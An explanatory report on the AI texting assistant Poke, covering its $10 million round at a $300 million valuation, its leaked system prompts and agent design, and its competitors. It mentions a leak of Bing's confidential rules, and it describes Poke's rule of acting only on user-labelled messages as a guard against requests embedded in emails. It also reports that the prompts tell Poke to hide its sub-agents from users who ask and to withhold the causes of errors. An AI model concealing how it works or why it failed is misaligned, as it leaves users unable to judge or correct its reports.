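# Poke's $10 million funding round at a $300 million valuation

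## What is Poke, and what was announced in April 2026?

Poke is an AI assistant that people text through iMessage, SMS or Telegram. It can answer questions, set reminders, and take actions in the user's email and calendar. The Interaction Company of California, a startup in Palo Alto, makes Poke. On 8 April 2026, Sarah Perez reported in TechCrunch that the ten-person company had raised $10 million at a $300 million valuation, on top of an earlier $15 million.

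Poke is what people in the industry call an AI agent, a program in which a language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT) answers questions and also chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email. The journalist Heath (2026), in *Poke is OpenClaw for normies, $136,000 for billionaires*, compared it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had caught on among programmers earlier in the year and takes some technical skill to set up. The "normies" in the title are people who aren't programmers. Poke's home page puts the word "proactive" first, meaning that the assistant may text the user before the user texts it, for instance about an email that needs a reply.

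The earlier $15 million was a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. In such a sale the company normally issues new shares, so the investors' cash goes to the company and makes it worth more. A valuation can therefore be post-money, the value investors put on the company just after the investment, or pre-money, which is that value minus the new money. Perez gave $300 million as the post-money figure, so the pre-money figure was $290 million. Investors paid $10 million for a small part of the company, and $300 million is what the whole company would be worth at the same price per share.

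### Who put the money in

Two days after the TechCrunch report, Heath wrote that Marvin von Hagen, the company's chief executive, had confirmed the new funding on ACCESS, a podcast Heath hosts with Ellis Hamburger. According to Heath, the $10 million came from Spark Capital, a venture capital firm.

General Catalyst, another venture capital firm, had led the seed round the previous autumn. Its *Seeding the Future with The Interaction Company of California* (2025), part announcement and part interview with the founders, is the fullest account of the company's early life, though not a neutral one. A third firm, the German investor Earlybird, also invested in 2025, according to its online portfolio page *The Interaction Company of California*.

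Both firms invested alongside a long list of angels, individuals who invest their own money. Poke's *GTM* (2026), a May 2026 job advertisement for someone to run the company's user growth ("go to market"), lists some of them, including Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Guillermo Rauch of the web-hosting company Vercel, Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and PayPal co-founder Ken Howery. The database entry Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for The Interaction Company of California* (2025) adds Dropbox co-founder Drew Houston and Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga. Scott Wu and Walden Yan also invested. They are founders of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and bought Poke's maker in July 2026.

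It is unclear whether General Catalyst invested more money in April. Alvaro de la Maza, a partner at the advisory firm Aninver who summarised the deal for an investors' website, attributed the $10 million to both Spark and General Catalyst. Heath linked General Catalyst only to the seed round. The company's advertisement does not settle the question because it omits Spark.

### From a tunnelling machine to an email assistant

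Von Hagen founded the company in 2024 with Felix Schlegel. As students, they had started TUM Boring, a team at the Technical University of Munich that built a tunnel-boring machine and took it to Las Vegas in September 2021 for the "Not-a-Boring Competition". Teams had to drill a tunnel 30 metres long and half a metre wide. About 400 teams submitted concepts and eight reached the final, but only two of those passed the safety inspection for the full course. The Munich team won by drilling 22 metres with a 22-ton machine that pressed steel pipes into the ground one behind another.

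These details come from the university's press release, TUM (2021), which also lists von Hagen as co-founder and project lead. The investor, General Catalyst, mistakenly attributed the contest to SpaceX, but the release shows that the organiser was The Boring Company, another Elon Musk business. The university counted 60 team members, while General Catalyst counted 65 engineers.

In February 2023 von Hagen, then a 23-year-old student, tweeted a screenshot of what appeared to be the confidential rules behind Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. TIME covered the episode at the time in *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*.

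Poke is a general assistant, but its founders told General Catalyst that they originally planned an email program with built-in automations. After talking to prospective users, they concluded that people did not want to learn another interface, and that those who could afford it wanted a human executive assistant who would handle most of their mail unseen and text them briefly about the rest. So the company dropped the email program and worked on the texting. It added read receipts and typing indicators, and let users interrupt Poke mid-reply as they might interrupt a person.

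The founders say that people testing Poke before its general release were giving up ChatGPT for it, even on tasks nobody had designed it for, and that this pushed the company beyond email faster than it had intended. They said this to their own investor, for publication, and gave no figures for how many testers switched. The product did expand beyond email, though. In late September 2025, the company was still presenting Poke as an assistant that turns emails into action on Product Hunt, a site where makers show new products and visitors vote on them. In November, according to Poke's *Release Notes* (2026), it added ready-made connections to about a dozen work tools, including Notion for documents, GitHub for code and Ramp for company spending. It added support for Microsoft's Outlook in December and for Telegram in February 2026.

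### Why the launch has two dates

Some accounts date Poke's launch to September 2025, when the company showed it to the public, and others to March 2026, when the company opened it to everyone.

The September launch came with news of the seed round and a short film, a love story set in Paris. Startup Intros dates the seed announcement to 1 September, while other accounts date it to the 8th. Poke was listed on Product Hunt only on the 28th, when visitors voted it into fifth place for the day, according to the tracking site hunted.space. New users still faced a waitlist and a "bouncer", the company's name for the gatekeeper at sign-up, and could haggle with the assistant over the monthly price. The bouncer was still in place in December, when the company fixed a fault that had sent several existing users back into "bouncer mode".

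On 19 March 2026 the company announced that Poke was "generally available without a bouncer or waitlist". The same release introduced recipes, Poke's name for ready-made automations that users can install and share. Writing three weeks later, Heath treated everything before March as a private beta.

When Perez's report appeared, Poke had been open to everyone for only 20 days. Any knowledge Spark Capital had of how people used the product must have come nearly all from users who joined while access was restricted.

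### Errors in the databases

Investment databases and summary sites quickly picked up the April round, and some got it wrong. De la Maza called it a "Series B", which is normally a startup's third large fundraising, after a seed round and a Series A. The company had previously reported only a seed round. Nothing in Heath's or the company's accounts supports the label.

Startup Intros' *Poke* (2026) uses the vaguer but harmless term "Venture Round". The entry is less reliable on the backers, because it credits the startup accelerator Y Combinator and its chief executive, Garry Tan, and mentions neither Spark nor General Catalyst in its description of the deal. The company's own list of investors in the May advertisement includes neither Y Combinator nor Tan. That list ends with "many others", so they may have invested, but one database entry is not enough to state it as fact. Startup Intros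 also files the seed round under the company's legal name and the April round under "Poke", so a search for only the legal name may turn up $15 million and no valuation.

The total funding is also slightly uncertain. The two reported rounds add up to $25 million, but the company said in the May advertisement that it had $27 million in backing, without giving a breakdown. The other $2 million could be small investments from before the seed round or late additions to either round.

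### What the company did not disclose

The company does not appear to have announced the April round itself. Its release notes go from recipes on 19 March to a new messaging option on 4 June without mentioning funding. This is weak evidence, because the notes cover the product and the company had just decided to post only major updates there. The public record of the round consists of the TechCrunch report, von Hagen's confirmation to Heath of the $10 million and its source, and the job advertisement, in which the company described itself as "a $300M consumer company". The advertisement supports the $300 million figure but does not specify whether it is pre-money or post-money, so Perez is the only source for "post-money".

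Nobody has identified a lead investor, the one who negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. Spark is the obvious candidate. It may have supplied the whole $10 million, in which case the question hardly matters, but this is unclear from Heath's sentence. The closing date is also unknown. The reports were published on 8, 9 and 10 April, but the money may have arrived weeks or months earlier.

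A bigger gap is the type of security the investors received. They may have bought preferred shares at a fixed price. Young companies often use a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") instead, under which the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. A SAFE commonly has a valuation cap, which limits the company value used to calculate how many shares the investor will get. If the April investors used a SAFE, the $300 million may have been a valuation cap rather than a price at which anyone had already bought shares.

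A government filing could clear up part of this. American companies that sell shares privately often use Rule 506, which exempts them from registering the sale with the federal securities regulator, and report the sale on a short notice called Form D. California asks for a copy within 15 calendar days of the first sale in the state (California Department of Corporations, 2019). The form gives the date of the first sale, the kind of security and the amount sold, but not the valuation. No Form D for Poke's April round has surfaced. Its absence is no reason to doubt the round, because some startups use a different exemption that requires no such notice, and others file late or under a name that is hard to search for.

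The company also published no revenue or user count alongside the round. The closest usage figure dates from September 2025, seven months earlier, when General Catalyst wrote that "several thousand" beta users had exchanged more than half a million messages with Poke, or roughly a hundred per person, over an unspecified period. By May 2026 the company was telling job applicants that usage was "scaling by orders of magnitude", without giving a number.

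## How does Poke turn a text message into an action?

When a text arrives, Poke works out what the user wants, decides which tools it needs (email, calendar, a connected app), then acts and replies. The company explains little more in its API documentation. Most of what outsiders know about Poke's inner workings comes from a leak. A GitHub user called elifuzz posted a set of its system prompts, the instructions a company gives a language model before a conversation starts. The prompts are dated 15 September 2025.

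The leak is unofficial, and the company may have rewritten much of it since, but it looks genuine. In the prompts, the company wrote that Poke could then only read Outlook mail but would be able to send it within a few weeks. According to Poke's release notes, full Outlook support arrived on 12 December 2025, later than promised but otherwise as described. Any detailed account of how Poke works still relies largely on these prompts, and so on the product as it was that September.

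### One request, step by step

Suppose a user texts Poke on Wednesday, "tell me if my flight on Friday is delayed, and warn the person meeting me". Nobody has published a log of such a request, so the sequence here is an inference from the prompts.

The message goes first to the model that talks to the user, which cannot search their mail or calendar. It passes jobs to agents that have the tools but cannot text the user. The company told the talking model to describe the goal, leave the method to the agent, and split complicated jobs into parts that can run at the same time. Here it might ask one agent to find Friday's booking and another to find out who is coming to the airport.

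A working agent can start its own helpers. In one example from the prompts, a user wants a document and related project updates, so the agent sends one helper to search Notion and another to search Linear, a tool for tracking software projects. For the flight, the obvious places to look are the airline's confirmation email and the calendar. The company also told the working agents never to make up information they can't find. If an agent can't find out who is meeting the user, it should say so, and the talking model should ask the user.

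Next, an agent stores the standing check as what the company calls a trigger, a condition paired with an action, both in ordinary English. In September 2025 there were two kinds, one that fired when a matching email came in and one that fired at a set time. The prompts contain no mention of a live feed of flight data, so Poke could wait for the airline to email about a delay, look the flight up on the web at set times, or both. The first method fails if the airline sends its notices to an address Poke cannot see, and the second can miss a delay the airline announces between checks.

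On Friday the airline emails the user that the flight will leave two hours late. A model that the prompts describe as "very small" matches this email to the condition, and the trigger fires. A working agent receives the stored instruction along with the email and passes the facts to the talking model, which texts the user.

The company knew that the small model made mistakes, so it instructed the larger models to silently cancel any trigger that had plainly fired in error. This check catches only false alarms. If the small model misses the airline's email, no other model reviews it and the user isn't notified, which is worse than a false alarm for someone with a plane to catch.

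The warning to the other person needs the user's approval. An agent drafts an email in the user's style, and the talking model shows the user the draft and asks whether to send it. An agent sends the email only after the user replies "yes" or reacts to the message with a thumbs-up or a heart. The warning would go by email because the company made that the default for contacting anyone except the user. A friend who is already driving to the airport may not see it in time.

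Poke might not need to ask again on Friday. The company told the talking model never to act on a trigger without the user's prior approval, but the user can give that approval well in advance. In another of the leaked examples, an agent sends a weekly report without checking with the user, because the stored instruction records that they have already agreed. The traveller could likewise approve the warning on Wednesday, which would help if news of the delay arrives while they are in a security queue.

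According to Poke's release notes, between November 2025 and February 2026 the company fixed faults that had made Poke confuse time zones and days of the week in automations, set reminders in Pacific time for people who lived elsewhere, and add the wrong people to calendar events. Some users had also got stuck in "approval loops" when drafting emails. A request that depends on "Friday" and "the person meeting me" could have run into any of these problems.

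### Why one model talks and others work

The company does not explain in the prompts why it divided the work this way, but the split has some clear advantages. The talking model can concentrate on tone, while the agents return bare facts and reference numbers for emails and drafts. Long search results also stay out of the conversation, which matters because a model can take in only so much text at once. Agents can also be reused. If one agent found the friend's email about Friday, the talking model is supposed to go back to that agent for the reply because it already has the thread.

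The disadvantage is that the working agents never receive the user's own words, only a version that the talking model has, in the company's phrase, "filtered and contextualized". If the talking model wrongly takes "the person meeting me" to mean a client at Friday's meeting, the agents will search for the wrong person.

The talking model receives messages from many places, so the company labels each one by its source. An unofficial summary of the leak, published on the documentation site Mintlify, lists user, agent, triggered, email and system among the labels. The company told the model to treat only messages labeled "user" as coming from the user. If an incoming email contains a request, Poke should therefore tell the user about it and not act until the user agrees.

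### What Poke remembers

Poke keeps notes on each user, including personal facts, preferences, writing style and how it handled earlier requests. It automatically adds these notes to the conversation, and when a conversation grows too long, it replaces the older messages with a summary. This lets Poke recall in June something a user mentioned in March.

The company gave the model somewhat conflicting instructions about these notes. It said they might contain errors and should be double-checked before being used for anything critical. But it also told the model to make an educated guess where possible before asking users to repeat themselves, and never to mention that it was consulting a memory. In the flight example, Poke might rely on a note that the user's sister did the last airport run and wrongly address the warning to her, leaving the user to spot the mistake in the draft.

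By the summer of 2026 the company was keeping this memory in Git, the system that programmers use to record every change to their code. Thornton (2026) described the arrangement in *How Poke stores not just code, but agent memories*, written for the Pierre Computer Company, which supplies the storage. Poke's recipes, triggers and generated files are also kept there, so in principle the company can look up last week's version of a trigger and restore it. Thornton reported peaks of 40,000 Git operations and 2,000 new repositories (separate stores of files) a minute. The piece is a supplier's advertisement, and peak rates are a poor guide to how many people use Poke.

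### How Poke writes first

Poke often texts users first, while most chatbots wait for a question. In the leaked prompts, the company noted that most messages in a typical Poke conversation were "Pokes", its word for reminders, alerts about important emails and other texts that Poke sends unasked. Gabe Perez, who reviewed Poke on Product Hunt, had it send an overview every morning at eight with the day's calendar, the emails that needed attention and notes for upcoming calls.

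Triggers make this possible, and they can work together. In one leaked example, a user wants to follow up with a colleague named Jony if he has not answered within ten minutes. The agent creates two triggers. The first fires after ten minutes, emails Jony for an update, and cancels the second. The second fires if Jony writes before then, and cancels the first. A flight check could likewise delete itself once the plane has landed.

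The company later opened triggers to other software. With Poke's Python toolkit, a programmer can create a trigger whose condition is "When a deploy fails" and whose action is "Send me a summary of the error". Poke returns a web address and a secret token, and the programmer's system can then set off the trigger by sending data to that address. Slow tools, such as one that installs a new version of a program, can also send Poke progress reports.

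A program can also message Poke directly. The company suggests that a sales team could have its customer database text Poke whenever a deal closes, with instructions to send a welcome email, schedule a call and set reminders for 30, 60 and 90 days later. Poke handles the message as if the user had texted it. The sender needs only the user's key, a long password that the company warns people to keep secret.

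It was harder for Poke to message users first on WhatsApp. In September 2025, it could write freely only within 24 hours of the user's last message, and after that it had to use pre-approved templates. A traveller who set up the flight check on Wednesday and sent nothing more would have received a stiff template message on Friday.

### Is it an advantage to use everyone's models?

Poke picks whichever language model suits the task, choosing among models from the big AI companies and open-source models, according to Perez (2026) in *Poke makes AI agents as easy as sending a text*. For example, it uses the small model to fire triggers because that job requires a simple decision about each of a great many emails, and using a top model would be expensive.

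The model that handles a request may also depend on the user's plan. On Poke's home page, the company promises Pro subscribers "frontier" models, the most capable ones available, for complex tasks, and promises Ultra subscribers frontier models for every action.

Von Hagen told Perez that this freedom was one of the company's main long-term strengths. He said almost all its competitors were big technology companies and AI labs tied to one provider. Meta AI, for example, would only ever use Meta's models, and ChatGPT only OpenAI's.

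Being able to use different labs' models gives Poke some advantage. If one lab overtakes another, Poke can switch, while a lab would find it awkward to put a rival's model in its own assistant. Poke can also use any lab's cheap model when it is good enough for the task.

But von Hagen overstated how tightly the big companies are tied to their own models. AppleInsider's *First AI agent for Messages business chat approved by Apple* (2026) mentions that Siri has ChatGPT built in, so Apple at least has been willing to use another company's model in its own assistant. Perez noticed Poke at the top of the leaderboard for Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. That suggests Poke uses the service heavily, but other startups could also buy access to it and switch between models.

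Poke's personality depends on pages of detailed instructions, which a new model may follow differently, so the company presumably has to test and adjust them each time it switches models. It also buys models from companies that sell their own assistants. Neither von Hagen nor the company has published a test showing that Poke does better with a mixture of models than with one good model.

Being free to choose between AI labs protects Poke from relying on the wrong one, but gives it no lead over other startups. The company did not have this freedom with messaging channels, where it depended on a firm called Linq to reach iMessage and on terms set by Apple and Meta.

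### Connections and recipes

Poke can only act on services that the user has connected. The options start with Gmail and Outlook and include a growing list of work tools, fitness trackers such as Strava and Oura, and home devices such as Philips Hue lights and Sonos speakers. Users can add their own connections to other services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking AI programs to outside tools. Poke's *Managing Integrations* recommends starting with a recipe, such as one that summarises the user's Linear tasks every morning.

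According to Poke's *Creating Recipes*, a recipe contains the questions Poke should ask a new user, the services it requires and a link for sharing. The author can also write the user's first message. For some services, authors can share their own login so users don't have to set one up. Perez reported that the company paid authors between 10 cents and a dollar, depending on the country, for each new user who joined Poke through their recipe, and that users had created thousands of recipes and automations within a couple of weeks.

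Shinde's *Flight Status*, a recipe in Poke's directory, covers half of the flight request. Users text Poke a flight number and date, and Poke tells them when check-in opens, when boarding starts, and when the plane is late, cancelled, airborne, halfway there or on the ground. Shinde does not mention warning anyone else or name a source for the flight data. The page carries a notice that Poke's team has not verified the recipe.

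Other recipes help users buy the ticket. Users of Poke's *Flight Deals Tracker* give a route, a range of dates, a maximum price and any preferences about airlines and stops. Poke checks fares regularly and texts them when one matches. Hanks's *Flight Price Watcher* has Poke alert users when fares fall well below their current average, rather than below a set maximum. The alert includes the cheapest dates and how long such prices usually last, and users book the flight themselves.

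*TSA Wait time checker* (Igene, 2026), a frequent flyer's post on the travel forum FlyerTalk, describes making a recipe that checks security waiting times at American airports. Poke had a working version ready in five minutes. The user texts an airport code, and Poke looks up the waiting time on a public website. Igene then made a second recipe that combined the waiting times with a flight tracker.

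Recipes took more effort to keep running. Another forum member reported a dead link, and on 23 March 2026 Igene explained that Poke created a new address every time a recipe changed. TripIt, a service that collects travel bookings, also caused trouble because it used an older login standard than Poke required. Poke applies changes to a published recipe only for people who sign up afterwards, so existing users don't get the author's corrections.

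### Why Poke texts like a friend

In the leaked prompts, the company asked for Poke to be witty and warm without overdoing it. Poke should keep its messages about as long as the user's, write in lowercase if the user does, and use no emoji until the user has used one. It should never tell two jokes in a row unless the user is enjoying them. The company also ruled out old jokes, including the one about the chicken crossing the road.

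Much of the advice is about what to leave out. The company banned "How can I help you", "Let me know if you need anything else" and most other phrases that make a chatbot sound like a call centre. If a user just texts "hi", Poke should answer with something like "what's up", or check whether the user is nudging it about an unfinished task. When a conversation is over, Poke may not reply. The software also splits replies at line breaks and sends each line as a separate text, as people often do.

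The company adjusted this over time. According to its release notes, in November 2025 it made Pokes shorter and cut down on emoji.

The company also told the talking model to keep up "the illusion" that Poke was a single being and never to mention the agents behind it, even to users who asked. Poke should refer to the agents' work as its own. After a mistake, it should tell users what went wrong from their point of view, but not what caused it. Someone whose flight alert never came would have no way to learn whether the small model had missed the email or an agent had searched for the wrong flight.

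Von Hagen explains this effort by saying that Poke's personality made people want more from the product. Testers of the email assistant asked it for medication reminders, sports results and advice on whether to wear a jacket. He told Perez that the company had to broaden Poke sooner "because people just like the personality and the humanness of it so much". The company also made Poke more personable and more likely to message users first.

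Outside reviewers had a similar impression. Heath found that using Poke felt more like texting a friend than prompting a chatbot, and Gabe Perez called the plainest interface the most intimate one. Still, von Hagen was promoting his own product, and the early users were an unusual group. By September 2025 most of them had got in by talking their way past the bouncer, and the company noted in the prompts that "great vibes" and a talent for negotiating had helped. People who pass such a test are likely to enjoy banter, but it is harder to know whether the wider public cares as much about it, because the company has not published figures on how many users stay.

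### What the company added in June 2026, and what was still missing

Poke arrived on Apple's official business messaging service on 4 June. Releasebot's *Poke Release Notes* (2026) lists several other features added that month. From 8 June, users could claim a username and set up an email address ending in @poke.com. From 18 June, they could text Poke a description of a website, such as a portfolio or landing page, and Poke would design it and publish it under their name. They can text again to request changes. The company first announced website addresses of the form yourname.poke.com, but Poke's FAQ now gives yourname.poke.site.

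The last addition, Poke Human on 25 June, handles tasks the software could not do. It passes phone calls, restaurant reservations, orders and ride bookings to a human operator. The operator pays for the ride or the coffee, and the company deducts the cost from the user's credit without a markup. The company promises that operators see only the details they need, such as the restaurant's name and the party size, and not the user's chats or connected accounts.

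In September 2025, Poke could operate a browser but could not log in to sites that required a password. It could still check people in for flights, which normally takes only a name and a booking code. The company described the browser as very slow and told the agents to use it only when nothing else would work.

As of 4 December 2026, the company still listed phone calls and orders as jobs for human operators, which implies that the software itself did not make calls or purchases. Only subscribers to Ultra, at $199 a month, had access to the operators. For those subscribers, the friend on the way to the airport could get a phone call instead of an email. Poke still worked with only one phone number per account. It could not connect to iCloud or Yahoo Mail, and the company had no immediate plans to add them. A traveller whose airline wrote to a Yahoo address would have needed to forward the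 mail or rely on Poke to look up the flight.

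## Was $300 million a high price?

$300 million was a high price for a ten-person company that had published no revenue figures, but other AI startups had valuations as high or higher in 2026. Guild.ai, which helps companies build AI agents, reached the same valuation in March. Instinct, which makes an assistant much like Poke, reached a valuation more than eight times as high in August. The $300 million is weaker evidence of Poke's worth than it looks, because the investors bought only about a thirtieth of the company.

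### What the $10 million bought

At a post-money valuation of $300 million, $10 million buys 3.33% of a company. If Poke's maker had 30 million shares after the round (the real number is not public), the new investors would have bought one million of them at $10 each. The $300 million valuation would be that $10 price multiplied by all 30 million shares, although nobody paid $10 for the other 29 million.

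An investor can accept such a price without expecting anyone to pay $300 million for the whole company that day. Suppose the investor saw a one-in-ten chance that Poke would grow into a $3 billion company, and otherwise expected to lose everything. At $3 billion, the investor's 3.33% stake would be worth $100 million, so on average the investor would break even, ignoring later share sales that would shrink the stake. Someone buying the whole company for $300 million would face the same odds but could lose thirty times as much, and might well refuse.

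The existing shareholders had their own reason to sell a small stake at a high price, because raising another $10 million at the seed round's share price would have meant giving up 8% or 9% of the company.

The high valuation relative to the amount raised shows only that the investors bought a small stake. Startup Intros took it as a sign of strong investor confidence, but a very confident investor would normally want more of the company. Nobody involved has said whether the founders refused to sell more or the investors did not want more at that price.

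The 3.33% also assumes a fixed share price. Under a SAFE capped at $300 million, the investors might eventually have received more.

### How much had the price risen since the seed round?

COINTURK FINANCE, a financial news site, reported a $15 million seed round at a $100 million valuation. It did not say whether the $100 million included the new money, and no other public account does either. The seed investors got 15% of the company if it did, or 13% if it did not, since the company would then have been worth $115 million after the round.

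The seed round's post-money valuation and April's pre-money valuation of $290 million cover the same shares, so comparing them shows how much the share price rose. In about seven months, it rose to 2.9 times the seed price if the $100 million seed valuation was post-money (290 divided by 100), or about 2.5 times if it was pre-money (290 divided by 115). On paper, the seed investors' $15 million had become $43.5 million in the first case or about $38 million in the second.

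Both multiples assume that the company issued no other shares in between. It may have issued some to employees, or to whoever supplied the $2 million by which its own funding total exceeds the two reported rounds. Any such shares would make the rise in price smaller.

Preqin, a database of private investments, lists Spark Capital and General Catalyst as joint leads of the April round. If that is right, one of the two firms setting the price had backed the company since the seed round. That firm would have known the business better than an outsider, but it would also have gained on paper from a higher valuation. The entry is weak evidence, though, because it describes Poke as a chat platform that has shifted towards dealings between businesses, while the company was selling an assistant to consumers.

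### Why post-money valuations tend to be too high

Multiplying the latest price by the number of shares only works if all the shares are equally valuable, and in startups they usually aren't. Investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights, such as a liquidation preference, that the ordinary shares held by founders and employees lack. Investors will pay more for this extra protection, but the usual calculation applies that higher price to everyone else's shares too.

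Two finance professors, Will Gornall of the University of British Columbia and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford, measured the effect in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020). They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings and modelled what each class would receive if the company did well or badly. They then calculated what the whole company had to be worth for the newest shares to be worth what investors had paid for them. They called this figure the fair value.

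Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 of the 135 were more than 100% above it. Once the professors corrected for the share terms, almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. The business-school news site Poets&Quants (2020) reported that ordinary shares were more overvalued than the companies as a whole, by 56% on average.

About 15% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return if the company went public, and 30% had given them the right to be repaid before every other investor. An investor with that much protection can agree to a higher headline price at little extra risk.

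The study does not show that the investors overpaid, since they may have paid a fair price for well-protected shares. The error comes from valuing the unprotected shares at the same price. Even sophisticated insiders misunderstand these share structures, according to *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations*, NBER's summary of an earlier draft. That draft put the average overstatement at about 50%, close to the published 48%. The consultancy Cornerstone Research later repeated the published figure in *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022) and predicted more disputes in which accurate valuations would matter. Its figure comes from the same 135 companies, so it does not count as a second test.

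As an illustration, if Poke's valuation was too high by the same 48%, the company was worth about $203 million. But Poke was less than a third of the size of the smallest company in the study, and it had raised money fewer times than a typical unicorn, so it probably had a simpler set of share classes. The April terms are also private. If the investors got few special rights, the overstatement was small. But the usual calculation applied the price of the newest 3.33% of the shares to the other 96.67%, so the error could be large if the new shares were better than the old ones.

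### What did investors pay for other AI startups?

Guild.ai's chief executive, James Everingham, told Axios that the company had raised $44 million across a seed round and a Series A and was valued at $300 million. Poke had the same valuation but had raised $25 million.

In June, Poetic launched publicly with $50 million in funding at a $500 million valuation, with OpenAI among its backers. It automates underwriting, compliance and fraud checks for large financial firms such as the insurer AIG and the lender SoFi (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI backs Poetic to automate underwriting and compliance*). An investor can ask customers like these what the product is worth to them, which is harder to do with a consumer app.

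The closest comparison is Instinct, a company Noah Shinn founded in 2025 that also makes a personal agent people text. According to Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, it raised $250 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in August and another $1 billion at $10 billion on 28 September. Martin (2026), in the Forbes Italia article *Un nuovo assistente IA vale già 2,5 miliardi prima del lancio*, reported that the August valuation was five times what it had been a few weeks earlier. Instinct was therefore valued at about $500 million earlier that summer, much closer to Poke's $300 million.

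The last column of this table shows how much of each company the investors bought, if the reported valuation was post-money.

| Company | Date | Money raised | Reported valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poke (seed) | September 2025 | $15 million | $100 million | 15% |
| Guild.ai | March 2026 | $44 million in two rounds | $300 million | at least 14.7% |
| Poke | April 2026 | $10 million | $300 million | 3.3% |
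| Poetic | June 2026 | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Instinct | August 2026 | $250 million | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| Instinct | September 2026 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

(Guild.ai's figure is a minimum because its seed investors presumably paid less per share than the later ones.)

Poke sold about a thirtieth of the company in April, while Poetic and Instinct each sold about a tenth in a single round. Poke's valuation is the least tested of the 2026 prices in the table because it only had to find investors for such a small stake at that price.

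Instinct's rise makes Poke look cheap, but it came too late to guide anyone in April, and after Cognition had bought Poke's maker. Instinct's own price is also hard to justify from public figures. According to Nexithon Technologies' commentary on the deal, *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), the company has disclosed no revenue, Shinn does not want to charge users at all, and Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch. Even with two million users, a $10 billion valuation would come to $5,000 per user.

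There is some evidence of demand behind the price. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with Shinn on a Chinese business site, reports that the number of users was growing by 10% to 11% a day, a rate that doubles it every week and so cannot last long. Purchases through Instinct were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. Most of that money goes to the sellers, from whom Shinn plans to take a cut. A 1% cut would bring in about $10 million a year, a thousandth of Instinct's $10 billion valuation.

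Investors often compare a company's valuation with its revenue. In September, Cognition raised money at a valuation of $48 billion, about 53 times its annualised revenue of roughly $900 million (Parekh, 2026, *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*). At that ratio, Poke would have needed about $5.7 million in annual revenue to be worth $300 million. If it was earning less than that in April, its investors paid more for each dollar of revenue than Cognition's did five months later. Cognition had also nearly doubled its revenue since May, while Poke had not published any sales figures.

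All these companies made the news partly because their valuations were high. Most startups raise money at far lower valuations and get little coverage, so although the table shows that other companies had valuations similar to Poke's, it doesn't show that $300 million was normal.

### The rivals in April, and the ones that came later

OpenClaw was the obvious rival when the round was reported. The program itself is free. Users install it on a computer they control, connect it to a language model and give it access to their accounts and files. It can have broader access than Poke, and technically skilled users can change how it works, but it is a lot of trouble for anyone else. Poke's users send a text and log in to their email, and the company runs everything on its own servers.

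Poke therefore had a clear advantage over OpenClaw for people who aren't programmers. But OpenClaw's makers had never packaged it for them, and a larger company could offer the same convenience as Poke. Heath anticipated this competition in the April article that confirmed the funding, writing that every major lab was racing towards AI that is "proactive and connected to everything".

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States, on 8 September. People can use it through its own app or through WhatsApp, which Meta owns, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's data centres. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, that machine has its own browser, so Muse can fill in forms on websites as well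 as work through connected apps. A year earlier, Poke's browser could not log in to websites.

The bigger difference was distribution. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way.

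Poke's last published count was "several thousand" users, from its private test a year earlier. Its user base has surely grown since, but would have needed to grow several hundredfold to match Muse's daily audience.

Meta can also afford to give Muse away. Zuckerberg expects it to be free for most people, with businesses paying a fee on the purchases it helps to arrange. More than a quarter of its users were already shopping with it, and their average purchase was over $200. Meta admits that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, but it can pay for that with advertising revenue and wait longer for the fees than a startup with $25 million can.

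Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI introduced dots, assistants that keep working in the background and take on tasks without being asked. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) describes each dot as having its own cloud computer and easy connections to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, text message, Slack, or Teams. So OpenAI now offered texting, which had been Poke's most distinctive feature, as one of several ways to use its assistants.

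OpenAI's pitch was also similar. In its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Poke likewise promises to message users first, and it usually asks before it acts. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. They already had accounts and payment cards on file, so OpenAI didn't have to find customers for dots.

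Apple and Google have a different advantage. Siri comes with every iPhone, so nobody has to sign up for it, and Apple decides how much of the phone other companies' assistants can access. Google makes Android, and it owns Gmail and Google Calendar, which many Poke users have to connect before Poke is useful to them. By September, Dotson counted an agentic version of Siri among about a dozen prominent products competing to become people's standing assistant. Parekh thought Meta was behind Apple and Google with Muse and would first have to win people's trust. People with an iPhone and a Gmail account already trust both companies with most of what Poke asks for.

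Poke's biggest advantage over Apple and Google is that it is independent of both. Someone with an iPhone, an Outlook calendar and project notes in Notion can use one assistant for all three, and can still text it after switching to Android. Apple and Google have less reason to make that easy. But OpenAI doesn't make phones or run an email service either, so dots have the same advantage.

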